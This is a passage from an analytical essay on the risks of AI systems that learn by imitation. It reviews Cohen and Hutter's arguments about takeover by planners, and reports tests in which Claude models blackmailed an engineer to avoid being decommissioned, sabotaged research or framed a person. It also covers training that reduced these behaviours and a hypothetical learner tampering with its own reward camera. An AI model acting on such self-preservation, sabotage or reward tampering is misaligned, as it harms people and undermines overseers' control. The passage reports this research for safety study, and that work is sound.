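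Cohen and Hutter make two replies. First, training gives such a planner no evidence that its choices affect a lasting world. The network receives a record of a situation, predicts what a person did next and is adjusted, but it never observes its predictions changing anything outside. Second, some other part of the network must already work out how a person would act, so the planner's only useful function during training is to approve the answer. A component that always approved would do just as well, so training would probably gradually remove the planner. They concede that this second reply depends on the design of the network and isn't decisive.

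Cohen and Hutter respond similarly to an argument Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2008. He argued that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and that a goal-directed process making these decisions might try to seize more computers to predict better. They answer that the process has only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so the simplest account of its own effects would include only that calculation. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a program able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan worked out inside a program has no effect unless something carries it out.

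The replies about effects on the world are more convincing for a program that learns from recordings somebody else made than for one that practises. When GAIfO controls a truck, each output moves the truck, and the next observation shows the result. To do well, the policy must account for how its outputs change the world, so ignoring those effects is no longer simpler for any part of it.

A practising learner might also be able to influence its own reward. If the discriminator judges camera footage, a sufficiently capable learner could earn a high reward by tampering with the camera to make the footage resemble the overseer's driving.

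Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they regard as a serious danger. Adversarial imitation from states has features of both, because it uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward for resembling a person. Developers who lack the expert's actions can avoid reinforcement learning by using a model to infer the actions and training the program to copy them, but then the program partly imitates that model's output rather than the expert.

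Christiano made a stranger argument in 2016 that applies whether or not actions are recorded. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will slip in harmful predictions at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that for any such explanation, there is a simpler one that produces the same data without the beings.

### Copying characters in stories

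A program trained on text imitates both the people who wrote it and the characters they wrote about. In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined a program that comes to treat its own recent words as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately sets up such a story. They argue that even then the program would write only what a human author would, and that no human author knows a plan that would really work.

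That is a good reply to concerns about AI taking over the world, but many harmful acts don't require a superhuman plan. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read a fictional company's emails. In one test, Claude learned that the company was about to decommission it and that the person responsible was having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

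The researchers think that safety training largely missed situations like this. It had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as its earlier training text led it to expect an AI to behave. In a variant of another test, which involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

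A novel about a blackmailing computer includes every word of the threat, so no actions are hidden from a learner trained on it. But the text may not reveal the author's purpose, which could have been to entertain or to warn. A learner that copies such text may therefore do things that no author would do or approve of.

### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether including reasons in the training examples helps. In their three kinds of scenario, the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

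The researchers first used Claude to generate thousands of similar scenarios, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave. For a second data set, they gave Claude extra instructions for its responses. The most effective were to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only the responses in which Claude behaved well. Claude was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation in the new responses, whereas in the earlier ones it often just ignored the chance to misbehave.

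A third data set contained no such scenarios. In it, Claude advised a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to get round somebody's oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The table gives the size of each data set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
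| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although the training scenarios closely resembled the test. The advice data worked far better with a tenth of the tokens, and the model trained on it also did best overall on a broader set of alignment tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than a later model did in situations unlike those it was trained on.

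We would expect this if reasons help a model handle new cases. A driver who knows that the overseer avoids aisle 7 because its floor is weak can avoid other weak floors too.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions may have changed the tone and content of the responses in other ways. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal, and advice about ethics was evidently not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when it first wrote the responses.

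The reasons also came from an AI, Claude, which explained itself in its visible responses with its separate reasoning mode turned off. They therefore don't record how any person made a decision. The experiment shows that training on stated reasons can improve behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model can recover the reasons behind what people do.

It also does not measure the effect of missing actions, because every data set contained the AI's complete responses. To measure this effect, researchers would have to hide the AI's messages and commands and show the learner only their effects, such as a changed file.

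Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. A large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers are unsure which part of the stories helped, and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

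OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less benefit from documents of a similar kind. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the aligned action, a second copy on the same number in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither. The documents in both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. All three copies were then trained further in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

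On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples ranked first and the one trained on bad examples ranked last, as expected. This order didn't hold in more realistic tests. In most chat tests, good and bad examples led to similar scores, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

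The two results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI didn't test whether reasons help, because it used only one collection of documents and had no version without reasons. It also didn't try examples like Claude's advice to users. But its result shows that describing and explaining good behaviour may have little effect on what a model does as an agent.

### Training after imitation

After a model has learned to imitate, developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning. Properties the model gained from imitation, good or bad, may not last through this later training.

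The formula given earlier for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point shows why, because it multiplies the old probability of each outcome by exp(score / β). Suppose people do something once in a million times, and a model that imitates them perfectly does the same. If that behaviour scores 10β more than the alternatives, its share rises from one in a million to about 2%. If it scores 20β more, its share rises to 99.8%, so a model that starts as a perfect imitator can end up doing almost every time what its user would hardly ever do.

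Further training can remove good habits in the same way. A forklift that has correctly copied the habit of testing its brakes from a pedal log may lose that habit if developers then reward it for fast deliveries and nothing in the reward depends on brake tests.

In the OpenAI experiment, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour in the chat and agent tests more than the documents did. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at preventing harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI's taught mathematics, coding and reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

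Later training therefore makes Cohen and Hutter's argument less reassuring, since it is about systems trained to be as human-like as possible. Later training can also supply a missing action. For example, a developer who knows that careful drivers test their brakes can reward the forklift for doing so.

### When missing actions matter in practice

For a chatbot trained on text, missing actions hardly matter, because people's words are already in the data. They matter more for robots and for agents that learn to use computers from video, if all of the following are true:

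- Several actions would look the same in the recording, and at least one is less safe than the others.
- The developers have no other evidence of which action the expert chose, such as a keystroke log or a force sensor.
- The system will face situations in which the choice affects the outcome.
- Neither later training nor a built-in rule makes the system choose the safer action.

The case of the office worker who saves before running a script could meet all four conditions. If the script crashes the program once in 200 runs, an agent that never saves will lose work about five times in 1,000 runs. But a test of 100 runs has a 61% chance of including no crash, in which case the agent would look as careful as the worker. The developers could find the problem by making the program crash on purpose during testing, but a video that doesn't show the worker saving would give them little reason to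 think of doing so.
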